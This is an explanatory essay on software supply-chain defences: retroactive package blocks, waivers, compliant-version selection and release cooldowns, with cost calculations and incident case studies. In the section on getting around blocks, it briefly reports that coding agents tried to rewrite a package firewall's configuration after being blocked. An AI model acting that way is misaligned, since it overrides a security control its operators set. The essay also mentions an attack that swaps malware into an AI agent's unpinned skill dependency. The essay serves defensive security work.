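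Sonatype's point about applications is strongest for vulnerabilities. A flaw in how a package reads images may be dangerous on a public website but harmless in a script that developers run on their own images. Sonatype's *Repository Firewall Best Practices* adds that administrators often can't tell which build requested a quarantined component. But this depends partly on how a company sets up its repositories. In a reply in *Optimizing Waiver Process*, Sonatype recommends giving each team or application its own proxy repository, which makes use easier to trace and allows different rules for each. Code that steals credentials is dangerous in every application, so a company can decide to block malware without knowing which applications use it, though it needs that information to clean up afterward.

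Sonatype's conclusion therefore holds for most vulnerabilities but not for malware. According to Sonatype's *Waivers with Firewall*, stored components are left available so that production builds continue to run, but no company wants a production build to continue if it includes a password stealer.

### Inedo's objection to quarantining vulnerabilities

Perlton, in *How to Block Packages in ProGet for Sonatype Users*, argues that quarantine is the wrong response to a vulnerability, even for new packages. The article is from Inedo, whose product ProGet competes with Sonatype's, and is meant to persuade Sonatype's customers to switch.

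Perlton compares quarantine to antivirus software, which can isolate a malicious file because the file is always bad, whereas the danger of a vulnerability depends on context. Old versions of Newtonsoft.Json, a data-handling package, might be fine in an internal application, but Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library, could put a company's cloud systems at serious risk. Perlton also objects that quarantining one package leaves others with the same vulnerability available, and that Firewall misses copies already in the repository.

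The point about context is sound, but the other two are reasons to block more thoroughly, as ProGet does. When an administrator marks a vulnerability as "Blocked", ProGet blocks every package affected by it, including stored copies. Like Sonatype's block, this one ignores context, since it treats the internal application and the public website alike. The important difference in the procedure Perlton describes is that a person assesses the vulnerability before the block takes effect.

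### The argument for blocking without waiting

Supporters of automatic blocking start from dotjem.com's point about late discoveries. They add that people act slowly on new findings, and that every build before they act can spread the flawed copy further.

Some evidence suggests that responses to vulnerabilities are slow. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among 12 participants from six US government agencies. One described gaps of several years between the reporting of a vulnerability and the patch. The participants also noted that, for many organisations, leaving software unpatched doesn't interrupt daily work, "so why stop developers?" At a similar meeting of ten practitioners from eight companies, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026), participants complained of constant alerts and conflicting results from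 different scanners.

These were small, invited groups, so they can't show how common the problem is. The complaints also weaken the case for automatic blocking, because if people ignore alerts when there are too many, a repository that turned each alert into a block would constantly stop work.

For malware, even a response the next morning may be too late. After the second LiteLLM compromise (version 1.107.0, October 2026), the attacker tried stolen cloud credentials the same day. Each additional build also matters more with malware than with a vulnerable library. If ten servers already have the vulnerable library, an eleventh adds little risk and the company can update it with the same patch, but an eleventh machine that runs a credential stealer may give the attacker access to a new set of accounts.

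### When a block costs less than waiting

A simple calculation can compare the two risks. Suppose a repository receives a finding about a stored package at night. Let

- *p* be the chance that the finding is right,
- *h* the hours until a person decides what to do,
- *L* the loss for each hour the package stays available, if the finding is right,
- *r* the hours that work stops after a block, and
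- *B* the cost of each of those hours.

If the package is malware, the company has to remove it anyway, so a correct finding leads to the stoppage sooner or later. Blocking at once costs *r·B*. Waiting costs *h·L + r·B* if the finding is right and nothing if it is wrong, which gives an expected cost of *p·(h·L + r·B)*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p·h·L > (1 − p)·r·B.*

A copy in use should be blocked automatically if the expected loss from waiting for a person to decide is greater than the expected cost of stopping work for a false alarm. Suppose a person will decide in 12 hours, each hour of exposure costs $20,000, and a block stops work for 4 hours at $5,000 an hour. Waiting then loses $240,000 if the finding is correct, and blocking loses $20,000 if it is a false alarm. Blocking is cheaper on average if *p*, the probability that the finding is correct, is above 20,000/260,000,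 or about 8%.

If the company could patch a vulnerability on schedule, the patch would not stop work, so the block costs *r·B* even if the finding is right. It is worthwhile only when *p·h·L > r·B*. If the vulnerability costs an expected $50 an hour and blocking costs $20,000, waiting 12 hours costs $600, so the block is not worthwhile even if the finding is certain.

These dollar amounts are invented, and the result for malware changes a lot with them.

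| Change to the malware example | Blocking is cheaper if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Work stops for 12 hours instead of 4 | 20% |
| A person decides within 1 hour instead of 12 | 50% |
| The block prevents only $1,000 of loss an hour | 62.5% |

The last row is the most important, because *L* should include only losses that the block can prevent. Cloudsmith's *Dependency attacks 2026* (2026) says that recent malware runs during installation, often before an advisory exists. By the time a repository blocks the package, the attacker may already have the most valuable credentials. The block still protects machines that haven't installed the package, but if few remain, it prevents much less than the total loss from the attack.

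A company with an on-call security team also has less need for automatic blocking. Paying someone to decide within an hour whether to block may be better than accepting more false blocks, at least for packages that many teams depend on.

For vulnerabilities, the calculation assumes that somebody will install the patch. If the vulnerability is certain, a loss of $50 an hour reaches $20,000 after 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. A block is therefore worthwhile if the company would otherwise leave the vulnerability unpatched for months, though a deadline for developers to update would usually be cheaper. An immediate block can also make sense if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If the expected loss were $5,000 an hour, blocking would be worthwhile when *p* was above one third.

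### How likely a finding is to be right

Tests of malware detectors give some real values for *p*. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) scanned 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and two false alarms a day, so about 55% of its flags were correct. *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 newly uploaded packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 of the 144 (78%) as malicious.

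Both figures are far above the 8% threshold, but they come from public uploads, most of which no company uses. Of MalGuard's 31 false alarms, 25 were test demonstrations and six were pranks, including a package that displayed "Crazy Thursday" to its user. Blocking these by mistake would do a company very little harm.

A false alarm about a package already in use costs much more. *One Detector Fits All* also monitored 1,596 packages used by a large software company, with its detector set to be more sensitive. It produced 1.24 false alarms a day, which the researchers considered a few minutes' work for a security team. If the repository had instead blocked the package after each false alarm, and each block had stopped work for 4 hours at $5,000 an hour, the cost would have been nearly $25,000 a day.

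*p* can be even lower for stored models. It would be below 4% at the false-alarm rate that JFrog reported for Hugging Face's "unsafe" labels. A rule that blocked every stored model with this label would therefore fail the test in the example, even before the company counted the high cost of replacing a model.

Blocking stored copies automatically makes more sense when people have examined the artifact and published a malware advisory. A person should normally review a detector's unconfirmed flag before any copy is blocked.

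### False blocks of popular packages

Confirmed findings can still be wrong. On 23 July 2025, a malware advisory listed stylus, a popular npm package for writing web page styles. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* explains that an account associated with stylus had published another package, which was malicious. The account was banned, and all packages connected with it were marked as malicious. npm replaced stylus with a placeholder, and builds that used it failed for about 12 hours, until the stylus maintainers persuaded npm that their package had never contained malware.

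Companies with cached copies had a shorter outage or none. Their security staff could read the code, conclude that the advisory was wrong and keep serving the package. An automatic retroactive block would have removed this advantage by making the repository refuse the cached copy too. The calculation would still have favoured a block that day, since official malware advisories are usually right. A company that blocks automatically therefore needs someone who can examine a finding and reverse the block quickly.

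Some products make it difficult to override a mistaken block. Under the first rule in Aikido's *Configuring Installation Policies*, malware is "Always blocked. No exceptions", even if an administrator has approved the package. This keeps a hurried developer from approving real malware, but if a safe package is wrongly flagged, as stylus was, a company might have to wait for Aikido to correct its data.

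People can also make the wrong decision. In January 2018 npm's spam detector flagged the user floatdrop, and an employee removed all 102 of the user's packages without investigating further. According to npm's incident report, staff recognised the mistake within 60 seconds, but most of the packages were not restored until 96 minutes after the removal. Meanwhile, other people had published packages, none of them harmful, under 11 of the vacant names. npm responded by requiring a second reviewer for emergency removals outside working hours and by improving its tools for reversing mistakes.

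More recently, a software bug caused npm to give security placeholders to at least 13 packages with names such as `c` and `4`, according to *npm Tooling Bug Incorrectly Marks One-Character Packages as Security Holders* (Gooding, 2026). Older versions stayed available, and npm corrected the error the same day. A company that treated every such placeholder as proof of malware could have blocked good copies of these packages.

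Nobody has published a count of false retroactive blocks inside companies, so these cases show how mistakes happen but not how often.

### Options between allowing and blocking

A company can choose a weaker response than a full block. Endor Labs' tool for controlling package downloads can block unsafe versions, warn about them, or remove them from the list the installer receives. Other vendors offer further variations.

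| Option | Build that accepts any recent version | Build pinned to the flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Gets the flawed version | Gets the flawed version |
| Warning | Gets the flawed version, with a warning | Gets the flawed version, with a warning |
| Grace period | Gets the flawed version until the deadline | Gets the flawed version until the deadline |
| Block for new users only | Gets another version | Gets the flawed version |
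| Newest compliant version | Gets another version | Fails |
| Full block | Fails | Fails |

In a *dry run*, the repository records what a rule would have blocked but allows every download. Administrators can use it to find rules that would disrupt work across much of the company. Veracode recommends starting its package firewall in a warning or audit mode. A dry run is especially useful for stored copies, because a new rule can affect years of accumulated packages at once. JFrog warns that turning on its on-demand scans can immediately apply existing policies to cached container images, and advises customers to review those policies first.

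A warning lets work continue and leaves the decision to people. Cloudsmith's *Vulnerability Policy* describes a setting that flags a vulnerable package and can also quarantine it. Given the complaints about alert volume at the two meetings, a warning with no deadline may achieve little. A *grace period* adds a deadline. For example, a repository could allow a vulnerable package for 14 days and then block it. This suits a vulnerability with an available patch but would be reckless for malware.

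Varnish Software's firewall can block a version for new users only. The company's *Enforcement by package type* distinguishes between "deny", which refuses a version to everyone, and "hide", which steers installers toward other versions but usually lets a build download the hidden version if the build requests it by name. On PyPI packages, "hide" works like yanking. The firewall can't identify new users, so a new project that copies an old lock file still gets the flawed version. "Hide" suits moderate vulnerabilities because it limits their spread without breaking established builds, but it would let anyone who locked a malicious release keep installing it.

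### Serving the newest compliant version

With *compliant-version selection*, the repository offers the newest version that passes the company's policies. JFrog's *Compliant Version Selection* describes how Artifactory finds the versions that satisfy a developer's request, Curation checks each against the policies, and the developer receives the highest one that passes. During the first LiteLLM attack, in March, a request for any recent version could have returned the clean 1.82.6 instead of failing. Sonatype's *Policy Compliant Component Selection* describes a similar function for npm and PyPI, which removes non-compliant versions from the list the installer receives.

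Endor Labs' experience suggests that serving an older compliant version instead of blocking the installation can remove most of the friction. *Customer Zero* (Powley, 2026) describes how the company used its package firewall on its own staff, with a rule against versions less than 24 hours old. The rule affected about 135 installations a day, roughly one per developer, and the failures frustrated people. In more than 99% of installations of a newest version, that version had not been specifically requested. After the firewall began serving an older compliant version, failed installations of Python and JavaScript packages almost disappeared.

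This is a vendor's account of its own product, and nearly all the blocks concerned new packages. Compliant-version selection has a serious gap for stored copies, because it gives the least help to the builds most likely to depend on them. JFrog's *Behavior By Package* shows that an npm installation fails if the lock file names a version that was compliant when the developer locked it but has since been blocked. A pip installation also fails if it requests an exact version that is blocked.

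JFrog also doesn't tell developers when it gives them a different version, although it records the substitution in an audit log. This is convenient when the replaced version has a vulnerability, but if it contained malware, developers could miss a sign that they were affected. A developer who ran LiteLLM 1.82.8 in the morning might receive 1.82.6 in the afternoon and never learn that the morning's installation had exposed their credentials. The security team should use the repository's download records to find developers who installed the malicious version.

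Neither vendor lists models among the formats this function supports. Silently substituting an earlier commit would also be riskier for a model than for most packages, because the earlier commit might behave differently enough to break the application.

### Waivers and their expiry dates

A *waiver* is a recorded exception that lets people use a blocked artifact. It helps when a vulnerability doesn't affect a particular application, or when developers need more time to replace a package. JFrog's *Manage Waivers* describes waivers that last from 1 to 365 days. A developer requests one with a reason, and either a designated person or the system approves it. When the waiver expires, Curation blocks the cached copy at the next download. A waiver with automatic approval and a time limit therefore works like a grace period, except that the developer has to ask for it.

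A waiver is permanent unless an administrator sets a time limit. An expiry date forces someone to review the waiver again, since circumstances may have changed. For example, a company might waive a vulnerability because only an internal tool uses the package, and a developer might later add the package to a public website.

Expiry dates also create work. Jonathan's company manages more than 30,000 libraries and had to keep renewing waivers for software it deployed only periodically. Each time the waivers lapsed, the development team was blocked again, which was tedious for both sides. If 1% of those libraries needed 90-day waivers, the company would have to process about 1,200 renewals a year, and reviewers would probably approve most of them without much thought. Sonatype's newest version can warn users before a waiver expires and extend it, which should shorten the interruptions but doesn't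 reduce the number of decisions.

Blocking fewer things is a better way to reduce the number. Sonatype advised Jonathan to let most packages through and block only those the company considers too risky, instead of blocking widely and granting exceptions. Companies can also vary the rules by group. JFrog lets them allow one group to use packages with critical vulnerabilities and apply a stricter policy to another group on the same repository.

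JFrog's support article *CURATION* tells administrators who withdraw a waiver early to clear the cached copy as well, because the repository might otherwise keep serving it.

A waiver for malware is justified only if the finding is wrong. The security team should decide this without considering developers' deadlines.

### How developers and their tools get around a block

A block that people can easily avoid protects them less than the calculation assumes. During the stylus outage, a post in the forum thread *Stylus* showed developers how to install the package directly from GitHub. By then the poster suspected, correctly, that the malware report was a mistake. But someone following the same steps after a correct report could have installed malware that their company had just blocked. Checkmarx points out that attackers could also have offered their own "workarounds", though it knew of no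 victims.

Software can bypass a block automatically. Composer, the package manager for the PHP language, used to try the original source if a download from a private repository failed. In a demonstration by Packagist, which runs a private repository service for Composer, the server blocked a package as malware, but Composer printed the warning and then downloaded the same package from GitHub. Composer 2.10 no longer falls back to copying the source code by default, and Packagist can now remove the alternative addresses from what it sends. Existing customers have to turn on the strictest settings themselves, because removing the addresses could disrupt their work.

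Powley found that most installations at Endor Labs happened during coding-agent sessions, and that several agents tried to change the firewall's configuration after it blocked them. A separate product detected and stopped these attempts.

Many developers don't need a workaround, because a retroactive block in a private repository can't stop a download that never goes through it. *JFrog survey surfaces limited DevSecOps gains* reports that 71% of 1,402 technology professionals worked for organisations that let developers download packages directly from the internet. Sonatype's *Shadow Downloads* says that some developers don't know their company has a private repository, and that some tools contact public registries by default. JFrog and Sonatype both sell products that address this problem, but this limit on blocking doesn't depend on their figures.

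Stricter rules may drive more people to these routes. Inedo says in *Our Third Annual “State of Software Supply Chain” Report is Now Available* (2026) that teams create informal workarounds when rules are too strict or alerts too noisy. The announcement is based on a survey of 500 professionals and follow-up interviews, but it gives no figure for how many teams do this.

Companies can reduce the temptation to get around blocks by explaining each one. Developers at Endor Labs at first saw only a 403 error and couldn't tell whether a package was malicious or merely too new. The firewall now sends them the reason on Slack. For confirmed malware, the message should also tell developers not to fetch the package from anywhere else and whom to contact if they have already run it.

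## Pinning versions and waiting before adopting new ones

A retroactive block takes effect only after a flawed copy has reached the company. Developers can keep some flawed copies out by pinning the version they have or by setting a cooldown, which makes their tools ignore very new releases. Both reduce the risk from malware but can also delay security fixes.

### What a pin keeps out and what it keeps in

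A project pinned to LiteLLM 1.82.6 on 24 March 2026 could not install the malicious 1.82.7 when a server rebuilt it. But the pin also kept LiteLLM's configuration vulnerability in the project until a developer updated the pin to 1.83.0.

Without a pin, code can change after somebody has reviewed it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a script for an AI agent named a Python package but no version. At the time of review, the package was harmless or did not exist. An attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the installer would fetch it the next time the script ran. Pinning the version prevents this with almost no effort. It would also expose a missing package during the review, because nobody can pin a version that doesn't exist.

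Pinning can cause problems because people tend not to update the pins. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which many developers were unaware of updates or reluctant to make them, even when a security advisory was available. GitHub's Dependabot and a similar tool called Renovate try to solve this by watching for new releases and proposing changes to the pins. But these tools can also bring malware into a project soon after an attacker publishes it. Research cited in the paper found that more than half of the schedules in Dependabot configurations were daily, and that other software automatically merged about 8% of Dependabot's proposals.

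### Cooldown settings in uv, pip and Dependabot

A cooldown lets a project keep updating while staying a few days behind new releases. The installer compares each release's upload time with the current time and ignores any release that is too new. PyPI has included upload times in its index since 2022 (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package managers need to cool down*), so the installers pip and uv can apply this rule without any change to the registry.

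| Tool | Setting for three days | How a security fix gets through sooner |
|---|---|---|
| uv | `exclude-newer = "P3D"` in `uv.toml` | A developer overrides the setting |
| pip 26.1 or later | `uploaded-prior-to = P3D` in `pip.conf` | A developer overrides the setting with `P0D` |
| Dependabot | None, because three days is the default | Security updates skip the cooldown |
| Renovate | `minimumReleaseAge` | Security updates skip the cooldown |
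| Cloudsmith | `within_past_days := 3` in a cooldown policy | An administrator exempts the package or version |

`P3D` is a standard abbreviation for three days. PyPI recommends putting the uv and pip settings in the machine-wide configuration so that they apply to every installation.

Dependabot's default cooldown took effect on 14 July 2026 (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Few projects had set a cooldown before then. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot adopted one over the ten months to April, most commonly for seven days. One project got the setting's name wrong, so its four-day cooldown did not delay any updates.

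Default cooldowns can also have exceptions. Recent versions of pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, wait one day by default before installing a new release, but they install it sooner if no older release meets the request. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, recommends setting the waiting period explicitly, which makes pnpm enforce it strictly.

A company can instead set the cooldown once, in its private repository. Cloudsmith's *Cooldown policy* describes a rule that hides new versions from every developer until they are old enough. A rule created in the web application exempts cached copies by default. The rule also doesn't hide packages whose source gives no publication date.

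Waiting usually causes little everyday inconvenience. When the data-processing project Apache Airflow adopted a four-day cooldown in March 2026, one of its requirements was too new. Potiuk (2026), in *Add 4-day cooldown for uv dependency resolution*, lowered that requirement from version 0.12.6 to 0.12.5.1.

### What a three-day cooldown would have stopped

| Case | Published | Time until discovery or removal | Would three days have kept it out? |
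|---|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug, on npm | September 2025 | About 2 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM and telnyx, on PyPI | March 2026 | 2.5 to 3.7 hours | Yes |
| axios, on npm | 31 March 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| Fake Qwen2 model, on Hugging Face | 27 March 2026 | 3 days until discovery | Perhaps not |
| Credential stealer, on PyPI | March 2021 | About 3 years and 8 months | No |

The npm times come from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* and Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns*. Both npm attacks added malicious releases to very popular packages.

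A three-day cooldown may or may not have protected users from the fake Qwen2 model, which gave an attacker remote control of the computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) dates the model's discovery to 30 March, the day the cooldown would have ended. Hugging Face then removed the model, so the cooldown would have worked only if the removal came before the three days were over.

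A cooldown would have been almost useless against the credential stealer. Toda and Mori (2026) report in *CHASE* that the package stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads, or about 28 a day. If the downloads were spread evenly, a three-day cooldown for every user would have prevented about 80 of them. Other users needed someone to find the malware, and then needed their own tools to block it.

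The best measurements of how long malicious releases stay online are from Santos-Grueiro, who reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day cooldown before adopting new releases would have kept out 36 of them. The longest known time online was 2.5 days, so a three-day cooldown would have kept out 40, the same number as a seven-day cooldown. The remaining release has no known removal time.

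These attacks were well documented, and people may notice such attacks unusually quickly. Santos-Grueiro also examined 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages. About 76% had a malware advisory within a day of publication, 83% within a week and 90% within 30 days. Advisories often appear after npm has removed a version, so the share that a cooldown would stop is probably somewhat higher. Extending the cooldown from a week to a month would catch only some of the roughly one in six versions that had no advisory after a week, and it would delay every legitimate release by a month.

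### Why a model's cooldown should start at the commit

A release on PyPI has an upload time, but a Hugging Face model can change without a new version number. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) examined more than 200,000 commits to over 50,000 models, but only about 1,200 releases. For most models, a cooldown therefore has to be based on the age of either the repository or the commit.

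The Mir2k models show why the choice matters. According to ThreatRoundup, the account that published them created all its repositories on 22 November 2026, four days before it added the malicious templates.

| Change | Date | Available if the count starts at the repository | Available if the count starts at the commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model uploaded | 22 November | 25 November | 25 November |
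| Second model uploaded | 24 November | 25 November | 27 November |
| Malicious templates added | 26 November | 26 November | 29 November |

A company that counted its waiting period from the repository's creation could have downloaded the malicious templates as soon as Mir2k added them. If it had counted from the commit, it would have waited until 29 November. Faisal reported the day before that Hugging Face had disabled the models.

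An attacker could easily exploit the weaker rule, which is based on the repository's age. Mir2k had 12 empty repositories, and if the account had uploaded malware to one of them six months later, the rule would have counted the new file as six months old.

A three-day cooldown counted from the commit would still have let in the first model, which already contained the hidden Windows program. Its cooldown ended on 25 November, the day before Düzgün scanned Hugging Face. A seven-day cooldown would have excluded every Mir2k revision and the fake Qwen2 model. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that models need a longer cooldown than packages. A longer wait is also easier to accept for a model, because a new revision is less likely to contain an urgent security fix.

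The date inside a commit is not entirely reliable either, because it comes from the computer that made the commit and an attacker can backdate it. Nesbitt describes a similar gap in Dependabot's cooldown for GitHub Actions, the components of GitHub's build system. Dependabot uses the date of the underlying commit, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown. For models, it is safest to count the waiting period from when the commit became public on Hugging Face.

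Cloudsmith doesn't list Hugging Face among the formats for its cooldown policy. A company can still apply the rule manually by approving a particular commit after the waiting period and pinning the model to it.

### Whether anyone finds malware if everyone waits

Paterson (2026) objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait benefit from the risks taken by people who don't. If users discover malware mainly by becoming its victims, a cooldown moves the harm to whoever installs first. If everyone waited three days, nobody would know more about a release on the third day than on the first.

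LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, reports that Paterson's deeper complaint is that registries distribute a release to everyone as soon as its author publishes it. Some systems already separate publication from distribution. Debian, a version of Linux, normally holds a new package in a section called "unstable" for 2 to 10 days before it moves to the next stage. The community-run Ruby package server gem.coop offers an index that leaves out anything less than 48 hours old.

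In a forum thread that carlana started about Paterson's article, a commenter who had written an early and influential post on cooldowns accepted that waiting is a form of free-riding. But the commenter argued that people who wait depend mainly on security companies, which scan new releases and have a financial reason to find malware quickly. The commenter cited the malware in LiteLLM, which scanners found, as an example.

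LiteLLM is not a clear example, because a crash at FutureSearch and reports from users exposed the malware. However, OpenSSF's automated analysis seems to have flagged version 1.82.8 about half an hour before FutureSearch found the malware, so it might have been discovered just as soon if nobody had installed that release. The analysis did not flag version 1.82.7, which also caused no crash that would have exposed it.

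Other cases support the reply more strongly. PyPI removed 109 of the 113 malicious packages that the *MalGuard* scan found among new uploads. OSV's *Malicious code in extra-huggingface (PyPI)* (2026) names Amazon Inspector, a commercial scanner, as the source of its report on a package that posed as Hugging Face software and gave an attacker remote access. Düzgün found the Mir2k models by scanning files on Hugging Face.

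Automated checking can also be fast enough to keep up with new packages. Toda and Mori built a system of AI agents that investigates a package in a median of 4.5 minutes. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so checking them all would take about 56 hours of computing per day, which three servers running constantly could handle. In a test on 3,000 packages, the system found 98.4% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 2 of 2,500 harmless ones.

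Attacks on established packages would add to this work, because they arrive in new releases of old projects. The system also reads only the installation script and the Python files that run when a program imports the package, so it would have ignored the `.pth` file in LiteLLM 1.82.8. Scanners also become less effective over time. In an experiment for *MalGuard*, one detector trained on malware from 2021 and 2022 caught 80% of the malicious packages from that period but only 53% of those from 2024.

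Paterson's objection is therefore strongest for malware that scanners can't recognise. The first clue may then be a victim's crashed computer or stolen account, and if everyone waited, that clue would come later. But this is a poor reason for a company to run new releases on machines that hold its passwords. The company could help detect such malware more safely by installing new releases early on an isolated test machine and watching what they do.

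Datadog Security Labs warns that attackers could adapt by programming their malware to stay inactive until the usual cooldown has passed. A scanner that runs the package for a few minutes would miss it. One that reads the code could still find it, unless the attacker keeps the harmful part on an outside server until later.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that treating every new release as equally suspicious is too crude, and that tools should look for unusual behaviour in each one. Sonatype sells a product that does this. Santos-Grueiro tested a simpler way of judging individual releases, an optional pnpm rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier ones had. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, and the attackers could have avoided detection for 15 of those by adding such evidence. A one-day cooldown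 would have stopped 36 of the 41. This doesn't test Sonatype's product, but it shows that a more selective rule isn't always better.

### Security fixes that skip the cooldown

Dependabot proposes security updates immediately instead of waiting three days. An advisory triggers these updates, so a fix that has no advisory yet isn't exempt from the wait. The exemption also applies only if the project has turned on Dependabot's security updates and alerts, according to GitHub's *Tame Dependabot*. Otherwise the fix waits like any other release.

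The exemption also gives attackers a way around the cooldown. An attacker who takes over a package could publish malware and describe it as an urgent fix for a critical flaw. The false description alone shouldn't trigger a Dependabot security update, but it might persuade a developer to override the cooldown in pip or uv. This attack is plausible but not well documented.

An attacker would more easily pass off malware as an update when a genuine advisory is prompting people to upgrade. Suppose an advisory names 2.4.1 as the fixed version of a package, and the next day an attacker with a stolen token publishes a malicious 2.4.2. Developers and tools that respond by installing the newest version get the malware, while those that choose the lowest fixed version get 2.4.1, which is safe.

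The exemption can also cover packages other than the one that needs the fix. For security updates, Dependabot sets the cooldowns in pnpm and Yarn, another JavaScript installer, to zero, according to Nesbitt. This prevents a project's settings from blocking the fix, but it could also let in very new versions of other packages that the fix depends on.

Real emergency releases are also hard to tell from false ones. In July 2023 a maintainer of semver, a JavaScript package for comparing version numbers, published a security fix for an older version by hand. The fix lacked the proof of origin that some earlier releases had, so pnpm's optional rule blocks it as a "possible package takeover". In April 2026 the rule also blocked a fix for uuid, a package that generates identifiers. The maintainers released the fix again five days later through their usual build system.

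Developers who tire of such refusals may create exemptions that are too broad. Santos-Grueiro found 290 GitHub repositories that exempted whole packages from pnpm's rule. The axios maintainers published version 0.30.3 without proof of origin, and the attacker published 0.30.4 without it too. Exempting only 0.30.3 would have kept out the attacker's release, which an exemption for all of axios would have admitted.

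Exemptions from a cooldown need the same precision. StepSecurity's *Policy*, the documentation for a commercial package registry, recommends naming the exact version when a fix is urgent. This exemption doesn't cover later releases, so forgetting to delete it does no harm. In StepSecurity's product, an exempt version must still pass a check for known malware, but the check misses malware that hasn't been identified yet.

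### How long a fix can safely wait

Willison supports cooldowns but concedes that when a release fixes a vulnerability, every hour of delay gives attackers another hour to exploit it. LiteLLM fixed the configuration vulnerability in version 1.83.0, published on 30 March 2026. A company with a three-day cooldown and no exemption for security fixes would have remained vulnerable until 2 April. During that time, anyone who could log in to its LiteLLM server might have used the flaw to run code there.

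The two risks can be compared for a single new release. Let *m* be the chance that the release contains malware that somebody will find during the cooldown, and *M* the loss from installing it. Let *v* be the chance that attackers will use the delay to exploit a flaw that the release fixes, and *V* the loss if they do. Waiting is better when

*m·M > v·V.*

Suppose, for illustration, that both losses are $1 million, *m* is 1 in 10,000 and *v* is 1 in 20,000. The cooldown prevents an expected loss of $100 and causes one of $50, so it is worthwhile. If attackers became five times as likely to exploit a flaw within three days, the expected loss from waiting would rise to $250 and the company should update at once. A good cooldown therefore depends on the speed of exploitation as well as the speed of detection.

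The argument for waiting three days before installing a new version depends almost entirely on malware being detected in that time. PyPI and GitHub explain that people usually catch malware in popular packages quickly, but neither gives figures for how soon attackers exploited newly disclosed flaws in 2026. Their evidence supports a three-day wait for routine updates, but not for updates that fix a known vulnerability. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw before the fix appeared, any delay in installing it is unsafe.

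The security exemption removes most of *v* from the calculation, because only fixes without an advisory still have to wait. It also adds back some of *m*, since a release that skips the cooldown gets less scrutiny. A company can reduce this second risk without waiting three days by having a developer take the lowest fixed version, check that the advisory names it, and read what changed since the version in use. For a small fix this may take less than an hour.
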